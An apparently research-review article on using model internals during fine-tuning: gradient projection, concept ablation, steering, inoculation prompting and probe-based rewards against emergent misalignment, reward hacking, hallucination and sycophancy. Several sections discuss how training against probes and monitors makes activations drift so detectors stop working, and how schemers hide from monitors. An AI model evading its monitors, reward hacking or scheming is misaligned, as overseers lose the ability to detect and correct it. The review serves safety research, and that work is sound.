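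The activations can also keep moving along u, because the optimizer changes weights, and the same weights affect many directions and tokens at once. Grant and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, one step of gradient descent moves an activation by a mixture of the gradients at all the tokens, and the weights determine the mixture. Suppose an activation has two numbers, with the concept along the first, and training pushes it by (1, 1). Projection reduces the push to (0, 1). But if the shared weights turn any push (a, b) into a movement of (a + 0.5b, 0.5a + b), the activation still moves by (0.5, 1), which is half a unit along the concept.

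Grant and colleagues tested gradient projection on their "evil" data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for one epoch (one pass through the data) and changed the gradient at the output of all 28 layers. For every token, they either removed the component of the training push along the evil vector, forced it to point away from evil, or forced it to point towards evil. To force a direction, they reversed the component where it had the wrong sign and otherwise left it unchanged. The table gives the evil score after training, with the coherence score in brackets, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

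| Defence during training | Gradient unchanged | Component removed | Forced away from evil | Forced towards evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 (89.4) | 89.6 (89.5) | 0.5 (81.8) | 96.1 (31.0) |
| Preventative steering | 23.6 (89.3) | 43.2 (88.7) | 0.4 (90.9) | 91.5 (64.3) |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.2 (97.6) | 1.1 (97.9) | 0.1 (92.5) | 90.7 (44.1) |

Removing the component along the evil vector made almost no difference compared with training without a defence, so the model can learn evil without a direct push along that vector. Forcing the component to point away from evil almost eliminated the trait but lowered coherence by 7.6 points. The same changes along a random direction left the evil score between 90.2 and 91.8.

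Pushing the component towards evil is enough to create the trait. When the team did this while training on ordinary answers, the evil score reached 97.7, though coherence fell to 47.5. Steering protected less well when the team removed the component, which shows that part of its protection comes from reversing that component. Inoculation prompting worked just as well without the component.

Forcing works only for a short time. Over three epochs of forcing the component away from evil, the training loss first fell to 2.03 and then climbed to 7.61, and coherence ended at zero. The average projection of the activations on the evil vector went from −22.8 to −859.8, whereas under ordinary preventative steering it settled at −30.2. Forcing imposes the same sign at every token and step, however far the activations have already moved, while steering's push fades as the model adjusts. The resulting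 model scored zero for evil, but only because it could no longer write sensible text. Forcing is therefore useful for studying what the gradient does, but not as a defence.

### When training finds another way

Goodfire regards its pirate-speech example as one case of a general rule that if fitting the data requires a concept, the model will eventually learn it even when it is projected out of the gradient. Goodfire advises against fighting gradient descent. Its essay gives no measurements to support the rule. Grant's results support it, but Grant also works at Goodfire.

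More independent evidence comes from *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Spotify and University College London. They trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model on insecure code. In one version, they compared activations on misaligned and aligned answers to find a direction, then projected it out of the gradient. They also tested their own method, GRASP, which projects out something different. "Misaligned" is the percentage of misaligned answers among the model's coherent answers to general questions, and "insecure code" measures how well the model learned its narrow task.

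| Training | Misaligned | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Labelled direction, one epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, two epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, two epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With the labelled direction, most of the misalignment returned in the second epoch. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to represent the malicious persona along new directions. The result after one epoch may also have looked better than it was, since the model had learned much less of the task by then.

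GRASP remained effective for three epochs, so gradient projection doesn't always fail. The method starts with an ordinary fine-tuning run and finds the strongest single pattern in the change to each weight matrix, made up of one input direction and one output direction. The developer then discards the fine-tuned adapter and trains a new one, removing that pattern from each matrix's gradient at every step. The developer doesn't have to name the unwanted trait, but the method assumes that the trait is the strongest pattern shared by the training examples. In a narrow, repetitive dataset, the strongest pattern could be the task itself.

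In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, a co-author of the original CAFT paper, gives a reason why some interventions hold and others don't. Gradient descent generally takes the easiest route to a low loss. If the only way to fit the data is to get around the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. If the model could also fit the data in a way the developer would accept, the intervention only has to make the unwanted route harder than the acceptable one.

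Suppose a model can fit training data containing insecure code either by becoming malicious, which has a difficulty of 1 in arbitrary units, or by learning only to write flawed code, which has a difficulty of 3. An intervention that adds more than 2 to the difficulty of becoming malicious will make the second option easier, so the model will learn that instead. If becoming malicious were the only way to fit the data, the same intervention would just slow the model's learning.

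Goodfire's claim and Nanda's argument therefore apply to different data. A model can fit the insecure code data in an acceptable way, by learning to write flawed code without wanting to enslave anyone. There is no such solution for the "evil" data, because the answers are openly cruel and a model can't learn to reproduce them without learning to be cruel. Similarly, a model can't predict the pirate texts well without learning to produce pirate speech.

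Ablating a direction during training can also fail to remove a behavior when the training data still requires that behavior. Coalson and Hong (2026) used this failure to strengthen refusals in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. Many jailbreaks suppress a single refusal direction, so the researchers wanted models to have several. They trained models to refuse harmful requests while projecting the known refusal direction out of the activations at every layer and token, and the models learned to refuse in another way. Coalson and Hong then found the new direction, projected out both, and trained again, for ten rounds in all.

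In the finished Llama3-8B, removing all ten directions at once raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0% to only 1%. The share rose to 97% in a comparison model, where each training round had removed only the newest direction and left the older ones available. The full method had made the model learn to refuse in ways that didn't depend on any of the removed directions. CAFT would probably have a similar effect on the "evil" data, with the model relearning the trait in activations that the hooks don't change.

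### Tests of CAFT by other groups

Few groups outside the original team have tested CAFT. Riché and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using nine pairs of one wanted and one unwanted trait, such as answering in French and being misaligned. Both traits in a pair could spread to new questions, so a method that limited the spread of both would not do well.

On average, CAFT offered a worse trade-off than preventative steering, inoculation prompting or the team's own adapters. It did slightly better than inoculation prompting in the three cases where a prompt couldn't bring out the unwanted trait. The confidence intervals were wide, and the comparison was somewhat unfavourable to CAFT because, for the four pairs involving emergent misalignment, the team reported the best of three versions of steering and of prompting but tried only one version of CAFT. Other layers or directions might have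 worked better.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested CAFT's ablation step in two small experiments with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. They used GRASP to find the directions to ablate, instead of CAFT's own selection method. When the model was trained on bad medical advice without a defense, 2.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Ablation during training lowered this to 1.3%, and GRASP lowered it to 0.5%. On medical questions, the ablated model followed the style of its training data more closely than the undefended model or the one trained with GRASP.

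The other experiment used financial advice from Reddit, selected so that 70% of the posts leaned politically right. Training on it raised the probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions from 0.336 to 0.473. With ablation it rose to 0.459, and with GRASP to 0.397. Ablation barely helped, but the problem may have been the directions used rather than ablation itself.

The most favourable figures all come from the original team. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite that team's results on insecure code, where CAFT cut misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% using principal components and to 2.4% using SAE features. The models still wrote insecure code 84.8% and 87.3% of the time, respectively. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a roughly tenfold reduction in two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, and notes that nobody has tested CAFT across the much wider range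 of model sizes the paper studied, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. It also objects that CAFT needs a new SAE and human interpretation for every model. This objection applies to the SAE version, but Riché and colleagues avoided both requirements by using principal components and a language model as the judge.

Ablating features during training can remove a behaviour even when the same ablation after training has no effect. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studied an unwanted behaviour that a model had learned from text warning against it. Setting four SAE features to zero while the finished model wrote its answers left the behaviour at 88%. Further training with the chosen features held at zero cut it to 0%, with a modest loss of coding ability.

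The choice of concept matters just as much. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes a method that blocks SAE features while fine-tuning ClinicalBERT, a model for medical text. Blocking features related to artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, but blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse, presumably because the model needed those features. This supports Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' general objection that ablation removes a concept even where the original model used it appropriately.

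### Four ways to counter a planted trait

Removing a concept from the activations is one way to stop training from strengthening it, and Bhalla and colleagues compared four others in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They planted five traits in Llama-3.1-8B, one at a time: the goblins described earlier, cheerfulness, avoiding conflict, formality and overconfidence. For each trait, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in the imitation stage. They then added preference pairs for 5% of the prompts in the DPO stage, in which the preferred answer showed the trait and the rejected answer was neutral.

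| Intervention | What the developer changes |
|---|---|
| Activation steering | Adds the trait's vector to the activations during training |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds a temporary prompt that asks for the trait |
| Token filtering | Leaves out the tokens that a classifier links to the trait |
| Reward shaping | Subtracts a score for the trait from the reward |

In reward shaping, the corrected reward is

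r′ = r − λs

where r is the original reward for an answer, s measures how strongly the answer shows the trait, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The score can come from a projection onto the trait's vector, a probe or an SAE feature. DPO has no separate reward model, but it treats the change in an answer's probability as a reward, so the developer can apply the correction there.

Suppose a cheerful answer has a reward of 2.0 and a cheerfulness score of 1.5, while a plain answer has a reward of 1.8 and a score of 0.2. Subtracting λ times the score from each reward, with λ = 0.5, gives 1.25 for the cheerful answer and 1.7 for the plain one, so training now favours the plain answer. If cheerfulness added 0.4 times its score to the original reward, λ = 0.4 would cancel that contribution, and a larger λ would penalise cheerfulness. A developer who wants more of a trait can add λ times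 the score instead of subtracting it.

All four interventions made the planted traits much less common than in the undefended model, though the size of the reduction varied by trait. Steering, inoculation prompting and reward shaping worked more consistently than token filtering, which was weaker on the broad traits, such as cheerfulness and formality, because they aren't tied to particular words. Filtering worked better on mentions of goblins, because a filter can find the words involved.

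### Traits that were already in the data

Planted traits are easier to separate from the rest of the data than real ones. Bhalla and colleagues got less uniform results when they tried to undo what models learned from the Dolci preference data.

The first interventions targeted five kinds of formatting: bold text, dashes, emoji, horizontal lines and tables. Token filtering and reward shaping were the best at restoring the rates from before DPO. But an intervention against one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too, because the probes and vectors captured formatted text in general. SAE features were more specific, though they left more of the targeted formatting in place.

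The team also tried to restore the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, which DPO had weakened. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward shaping did so fairly consistently without making the models refuse more harmless requests. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the team dropped it from the comparison.

Steering on the preferred answers worked poorly, and afterwards the refusal vector had less effect on the model, even when Bhalla and colleagues recomputed it. They suggest that the data still trained the model to comply, so it learned to do so despite the vector. Steering towards refusal on the rejected answers worked better. Reward shaping has an advantage here because it changes what training rewards, whereas steering at one layer leaves the original reward in place, so the model is still rewarded for working around the steering.

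The hardest cases were four narrow behaviours: flattering users about physics, writing questionable fan fiction, recognising which benchmark a question came from, and inventing links to resources on sensitive topics. Even with the best intervention for each behaviour, only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. For fan fiction, the team had filtered matching examples out of the DPO data, but the model still wrote more of it after training. They found many more such examples in the data from the earlier imitation stage, and suspect that related examples in the DPO data strengthened what the model had already learned there.

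## Can a probe's score be used as a training signal without ruining the probe?

Reward shaping can subtract a probe's score from the reward. Goodfire used its reward-hacking probes only to detect hacks, so their scores did not affect training. When a probe's score does affect training, the score can fall because the model behaves better or because the probe has stopped working on that model. Models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it. The size of this risk depends on how the developer uses the probe in training.

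### Three designs

The most direct design adds the probe's score to the loss:

total loss = L + λ(h · v)

where L is the ordinary loss, h the activation, v the probe's direction and λ the weight on the score. The backward pass goes through the probe, so the gradient at h gains an extra λv. With v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and λ = 0.5, every activation that the probe reads gets an extra push of (−0.3, −0.4, 0), whatever the model is writing. This design rewards a change in the activations themselves. The loss falls if they move away from v, even if the text stays exactly the same. Goodfire accepts that naive training of this kind makes the probe lose its effectiveness without changing the underlying behaviour.

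In reinforcement learning, the developer can subtract the score from the reward instead. The update for each answer is then proportional to

(r − λs − b) × gradient of log p(answer)

where r is the reward for the task, s the probe's score, p(answer) the probability the model gives that answer, and b the average reward in a group of attempts, after the subtraction. Suppose two answers both earn a task reward of 1, the probe scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and λ is 1. Their rewards become 0.1 and 0.9, and the average is 0.5. Training therefore makes the first answer less likely, with a weight of −0.4, and the second more likely, with a weight of +0.4. The score is only a number in this formula, so no gradient flows through the probe, and the update carries no information about how the same answer could have scored lower. What it rewards is a change in what the model writes. *The most forbidden technique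 is not always forbidden*, a 2026 review by a researcher at the group Aether, credits Taufeeque and colleagues with the proof. The activations can still shift as a side effect, because the same weights produce both them and the text.

A developer using this second design also has to choose whether the probe reads the activations of the model in training or those of a frozen copy, which processes the finished text but isn't updated. With a frozen copy, the reward depends only on the text, not on the trained model's own activations.

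The third design retrains the probe during training, and its score can be used in either the loss or the reward. A fixed probe reads one direction, so its score falls once the activations leave that direction. Retraining lets the probe find the new direction, and training then pushes the score down again. After enough rounds, the score stays low only if the model has stopped the behaviour or its activations no longer represent the behaviour in a form that such a probe can find.

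### The case for keeping internals out of training

Mowshowitz gave the best-known version of the objection in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He argues that a developer may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on the technique used to analyse that method, because people need that technique to detect misbehaviour. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), which sets out both sides, traces the idea to a 2022 line by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

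One commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda's defence of such work, argued that internals deserve special protection because they are the last thing a developer can check. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and, if training makes that reasoning unreliable, the activations. Once training has used the activations too, a probe may stop detecting bad behaviour only because the signal has moved.

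MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) gives a numerical example of how training on a misalignment test can make it less informative. Suppose that only 10% of the models a company trains are aligned, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the company uses the test only after training and discards every model that fails, then out of 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones pass, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the company instead adds the test to the training loss, and a small change in the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass without making it aligned, then nearly every model passes and the chance that a passing model is aligned goes back to 10%. MacDermott derives the 50% figure from the assumptions but offers the 10% figure as an intuition, since nobody can be sure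 what path training would take.

Saving the test has a price. Only 180 of the 1,000 models pass, so the company would have to train between five and six models, on average, to get one it could use. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that training on a test might also produce more aligned models in the first place. Bayes' rule covers both effects:

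odds of aligned, given a pass = (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass) × odds of aligned before the test

Training on the test pushes the first factor towards 1, but it may raise the second. The last row of this table shows the result if it raises the share of aligned models to 60%.

| Use of the test | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
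|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved for the end | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Trained on, models no better | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Trained on, models much better | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

On these numbers, training on the test is the better choice if it gets the share of aligned models above 50%. But companies in the second and third rows both see a model that passes, so they would need another test to find out which row they were in.

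Another essay, *When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, considers models that deliberately hide their aims. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being aligned, a 30% chance of being a schemer that the monitor catches and a 10% chance of being a schemer that it misses. If training removes the schemers that the monitor catches, without favouring either of the other two kinds, the chance of an aligned model rises to 86%, but the chance of an undetected schemer also rises, to 14%. The essay concludes that, on these assumptions, someone worried about catastrophe should almost never train against such a monitor. It adds that this simple calculation leaves out the hope that training generalises, so that penalising the schemers the monitor catches also makes undetected ones rarer.

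### Is it an empirical question?

Nanda thinks a probe's score can be used as a training signal without ruining the probe. All training pushes a model towards an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and developers already base such proxies on the model's outputs. He sees no principled reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. Internals might also capture things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test.

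He also doubts that probes currently provide much of a test to protect. In early 2026, he wrote that he knew of no lie detector he trusted and that he considered the use of model internals in companies' safety reports experimental. This argument is now slightly weaker, because Anthropic later used activations to find signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview.

Nanda worries mainly about retraining the probe during training. If a company trains a model against a frozen probe, it can probably fit a new one afterwards, but if it regularly retrains the probe, it may produce a model that no probe works on. The closest evidence is an experiment, described in the Aether review, in which models learned to cheat on a coding task through reinforcement learning. The AUC of existing deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, but a new probe built for the task still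 reached 1.00. However, fitting a new probe requires labelled examples from the trained model, which are easy to collect when a program can check for cheating but very hard to collect for a goal that the model conceals.

A commenter questioned the line Nanda draws, asking why the next shift should be any worse if a new probe could still read the behaviour after the first. Nanda answered that repeated retraining puts pressure on "the property of being probeable". There's little evidence either way. According to the Aether review, refreshing the probe during training made little difference to how honest the models became, which suggests that the benefit Nanda expected from retraining may also be small.

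People also disagree about the second design, which uses the probe's score as a reward without passing gradients through the probe. Nanda finds this less worrying. Another commenter expected it to do more harm, arguing that gradients through one probe would probably break only that probe, while reinforcement learning might teach the model something that defeats many probes. Nanda replied that he would rather run the experiment.

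The same discussion included a comparison with reward models, which are language models that score answers and which companies have long used to train assistants. Many reward models compute the score with a single linear layer on the last activations, which makes them a kind of probe, and training with their scores does not seem to have ruined interpretability. But a reward model is normally a separate network that stays fixed while it scores text from the model being trained. It is therefore a good precedent for a probe on a frozen copy, but much weaker evidence about a probe on the model being trained.

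Goodfire proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and a different set for testing. Tools used in training have to use little compute, because they run at every step. A final test happens once, so it can use slow and thorough methods, such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Nanda makes the related point that interpretability can fail partially. If linear probes fail, nonlinear ones might still work, and if a probe for one concept fails, probes for others may be fine.

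The proposal works only if the two sets of tools don't fail together. Goodfire admits that many tools share assumptions about how models store concepts, which limits how different they can be. The Aether review accepts training on internals only if the developer keeps some measures uncorrelated with the ones used in training, and notes that this correlation is hard to measure. Two detectors may miss the same things from the start, or they may start out missing different things and both get worse once training targets either one.

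### Who has to prove what?

The commenter who described the chain from behaviour to activations also worried that companies will, by default, use any method that helps unless somebody has already shown that it hides misbehaviour. As evidence, the commenter said that Anthropic had at first trained on its models' written reasoning, and that OpenAI had needed a whole paper to argue that such training was harmful. If a probe seemed to cure reward hacking, companies would likewise use it without first checking it against a detector kept out of training. The commenter called this burden of proof "completely unreasonable and inverted".

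Nanda answered that the check is easy, so outsiders could do it even if a method's inventor didn't, and that he would probably give the job to a research trainee. He added that critics who show that a method damages a probe would also have to show that the method fails at its purpose, or that the tool it breaks was worth having.

He expected there to be time for this, because using internals would be a "massive pain" in the software companies use for frontier training. Another participant estimated that the engineering would take a few days. If that is right, a company could adopt a method without telling outsiders, well before any of them had tested it.

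The two sides disagree less about frontier models than their slogans suggest. Goodfire says its own proposals would need extensive testing before being used in a frontier run. It seems reasonable to expect that testing from whichever company wants to use a probe's score in such a run, since it has the model and would benefit. Requiring the same testing before experiments on small models makes little sense, because those experiments are how the testing would be done.

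### A probe on a frozen copy

Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) ran the fullest test of the frozen-copy design in *Features as Rewards*. They used probes to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google.

1. The model wrote long answers to questions that call for many facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search, marked which claims were false.
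2. The team used these labels to train two probes. One finds factual claims in an answer, and the other estimates whether each claim is false.
3. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model had to reconsider it separately. It could keep the claim, retract it or correct it.
4. A frozen copy of the original model read the result. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, scored whether the error had been resolved.
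5. The reward was that score multiplied by two others, for being readable and for staying on topic. The original model gave those two in words. Multiplying them meant that a high probe score couldn't make up for nonsense.

Training lasted about 360 steps. Computing the rewards for the first 300 cost roughly $3,800, and the team estimates that having Gemini check the facts would have cost $344,000.

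Hallucinations fell by 58%, but most of that reduction comes from the full system rather than the trained model alone. The system keeps the probes running while the model is in use. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 candidate replies, and the probes help choose one.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
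| Corrections inserted into an answer prevent later errors | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

Without extra training, the original model already hallucinated about 30% less when the team monitored it in the same way and inserted its corrections into its answers. The 10 points in the first row are therefore the clearest measure of what the model learned from the probe. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so the improvement doesn't come from saying less. MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and nine other benchmarks moved by a point or less.

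Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes still worked after training by using them to pick the best of 32 replies, once with activations from the original model and once with activations from the trained one. Gemini then graded the chosen replies. The success rates were practically the same, so in the one training run tested, the probes could still rank replies using activations from the model they had helped to train. The probes that detect false claims also remained usable on the trained model, where 85% of their flags were right and they caught 56% of the hallucinations.

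Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the same work, calls this "only a first data point" for using interpretability in training without spoiling it as a test. The result is encouraging for the frozen-copy design. It is only weak evidence about the other two designs, because the reward did not use the trained model's activations, so training had no direct pressure to change them. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that much longer training might change the outcome. The task was also forgiving. The Aether review notes that a model can easily learn to state what it knows and admit ignorance about the rest, so honest answers that earn a high reward are easy to find. The team tested only probes for hallucination, so we don't know whether a probe for deception, for example, would have survived equally well.

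Using a frozen copy also loses much of the benefit of reading internals. The copy processes the trained model's text and produces its own activations, so a probe on the copy can score whether a correction looks sound. But it can't detect whether the trained model behaved well only because it had recognized a test, unless the text shows this. To detect that from activations, the probe has to read the model being trained.

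### A probe on the live model

Wong, Engels and Nanda tried this with Qwen3-4B in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). In their main experiment, the model worked on programming problems in a setting with a loophole that let it pass without a correct solution. A probe read the live activations, and answers it flagged lost reward. The team trained ten models for each version of the experiment.

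When the probe was built from other kinds of data, the model still learned to exploit the loophole in most runs. To check whether the probe itself had degraded, the team ran the same answers through the trained and original models and compared the probe's scores, which range from 0 to 1. The trained model's activations scored 0.24 lower on average. Since the text was identical, the difference had to come from the model's internals.

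A second probe, built from the outputs of three earlier runs with the same loophole, prevented hacking much better. When the team repeated those three runs with the probe in place, its readings didn't drift. In seven new runs, hacking stayed low but the readings drifted by 0.32. Training can therefore damage a probe even when the model behaves well, and a developer who looked only at the training results would have had no reason to check for the damage.

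Dropping flagged answers from training, instead of penalising them, prevented the drift completely, though hacking still emerged in some runs. A dropped answer gives training less information about the probe than a penalty does. Wong and colleagues recommend dropping flagged answers when using probes, along with a more sensitive threshold and easier problems. On a medical task where the loophole rewarded agreeing with the patient, the combination reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole. On a biography-writing task, it reduced hallucination only slightly.

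Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary penalty was enough to make a model shift its activations away from what the probe detects. This partly conflicts with the earlier results in the Aether review, where activations drifted just as much when no probe was involved. The two groups used different models and tasks, so each may be right about the ones it studied.

### Experiments that could settle it

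A decisive experiment would compare all the designs on the same model and data, using a behaviour that researchers can verify without a probe. One group of runs would train without a probe, because activations drift anyway. The other four groups would use gradients through the probe, a reward from the live model, a reward from a frozen copy, and a probe retrained during training. Each group needs several runs, and the ten that Wong and colleagues used is a sensible number given how much their results varied.

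Before training, the researchers would set aside detectors that won't be used in it: probes built from other data or at other layers, a nonlinear probe, an activation oracle, and probes for unrelated properties. After training, they would measure how often the behaviour actually occurs and how well each detector identifies the remaining cases.

| Bad behaviour after training | Held-out detectors on the remaining cases | What follows |
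|---|---|---|
| Falls | Still work | The design did its job, at no visible cost to testing |
| Falls | Fail | The design did its job but used up a test |
| Persists | Still work | The design failed, and the developer can tell |
| Persists | Fail | The design failed, and a clean reading hides it |

Critics expect the direct designs to end up in the last row. If Nanda is right, at least some detectors will keep working after training against a frozen probe. A result in the second row would not settle the question, because the answer would depend on how much anyone needed the lost test. Successful training also makes it harder to measure whether the detectors still work. If only 1% of answers are still bad, researchers need 10,000 answers to get 100 bad ones to try the detectors on.

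Detectors that are meant to be held out of training have to actually stay out of it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that companies can accidentally optimize against a held-out signal in many ways, and then trust a measurement that is no longer meaningful. Choosing between finished runs by their held-out scores would also weaken the test, though much less than training on those scores by gradient descent.

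These experiments can start on models smaller than frontier models. The two main experiments so far used models of 4 and 12 billion parameters, and models of that size would be enough to show whether the designs differ, whether fresh probes recover the signal and which detectors fail together. But results from a small model can't show that a larger one will respond the same way, and Wong and colleagues expect that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways during training. Before relying on a probe's score in a frontier run, a company would need at least one matched pair of runs, with and without the score, on a model close to the frontier model, and a detector that neither run had used.

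## Could the same research be done on open-weight models?

Much of it could. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can read and change its activations at any layer, during or after training, and can publish the results without a company's approval. Outsiders need a closed model only for questions they can't answer with open ones. Those questions depend on how closely open models resemble closed ones in ability and training.

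### The gap in ability

In late 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three to six months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score on an index that compares models over time. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

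The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged behind closed models by an average of four months on its index since January 2026. The lag is longer in some subjects. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model matched the cyber capabilities that closed models had shown six to seven months earlier.

These comparisons leave out unreleased models, which Raschka notes may have reached the same scores earlier. Two models with the same score may also represent a trait such as deception differently if companies trained them with different data and different reinforcement learning.

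### What a large experiment costs

A model near the frontier needs many chips just to hold it in memory. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters alone take up 2.2 terabytes, which would fill 28 H100 chips. Updating every weight usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 220 chips, because the software also stores gradients and the optimizer's running averages. Training a LoRA adapter instead avoids most of the extra memory.

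At $2 per chip-hour, 28 chips cost about $1,300 a day and 220 cost about $10,600. These are minimum costs, because activations also take up memory and comparing results with and without a defence requires at least two runs. Grant and colleagues' 15-minute training run on a 7-billion-parameter model would cost 50 cents at the same rate. Shared hosting can spread the cost of a large model over many researchers.

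Training a model from the beginning costs far more. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that training Ai2's 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which comes to $2.75 million at the same hourly price. Pretraining and related early stages took 47 days, and post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, took nine. They also quote $5.576 million for DeepSeek V3, a much larger Chinese model. The Olmo figure leaves out the cost of the research that produced the training recipe.

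Few outside groups could pay for two such runs to test one intervention. Repeating only the post-training is more realistic. If Olmo's post-training used the whole cluster, it cost about $440,000, including repeated runs to choose the settings.

### Weights without the training data

With open weights, a researcher can train a model further but usually can't repeat the training that produced it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. To find out whether preventative steering would have kept a trait out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a researcher would need the checkpoint from before the trait appeared and the data or reinforcement learning tasks used after that point, none of which are contained in the finished weights.

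A few models come with much more than weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for releases that also include training data and code. It places Nvidia's Nemotron models partway to that standard because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of their data. Olmo 3 is open source in this sense. Ettinger and colleagues released the data and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of training, so a researcher can restart training partway through, change one thing and continue.

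Goodfire's work on preference data depended on this. Leon Bergen, a Goodfire researcher, told Ai2 that the team could change one part of the training and compare the result with Ai2's official checkpoints, so they didn't have to guess which part had caused an effect.

The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, though. The five models in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, a fully open release from November 2026, have between 275 million and 2.7 billion. Researchers therefore have to choose between the most capable open models and the ones with a complete training record.

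Most tests of steering, ablation and probe-based training have used models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, mainly because of cost. The weights of much larger models are public, and Goodfire has already read activations in one of them, Kimi K3, to detect reward hacking. Researchers could run a steering experiment on a model of that size without the developer's permission, but they would need more chips and more engineering.

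### Are small test cases realistic?

Tests can differ from a company's training in ways other than size. Most experiments deliberately create the unwanted behaviour by fine-tuning a model on a small dataset about a single subject. Researchers call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. If narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces in the activations, methods that read or change activations will appear to work better in these experiments than they would in a company's training.

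*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found such marks in most of the 33 altered models it examined, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become misaligned after training on bad advice, six had been trained to play a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had been trained to express a love of cats.

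The team ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, the differences indicated its subject. Adding them to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text made the output resemble the fine-tuning data.

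Minder and colleagues then asked agents built on GPT-5 to work out what each model had learned. Some agents received the results of this analysis, while others could only chat with the models.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Identified the general subject | Also identified many details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
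| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The likely cause is overfitting. When every training example concerns cakes, the model can lower its loss by keeping the idea of cakes active constantly. To check this, the team found the direction in which each fine-tuned model's activations differed from the original model's, and replaced the fine-tuned model's value along that direction with the original's. The fine-tuned models then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better.

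Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 synthetic documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agents could, on average, name no more than the general subject. With ordinary text mixed in, one small Llama model also learned the false facts less well. Concept-ablation fine-tuning did little to remove the traces. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left few or no traces.

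These results suggest that some monitors tested on narrow datasets would do worse on a company's own post-training, where a few harmful examples may be scattered among hundreds of thousands of others. Ablation could also work less well, because the developer first has to find the unwanted direction. This objection applies less to Bhalla and colleagues' work on the Dolci data, which is a real and varied preference dataset.

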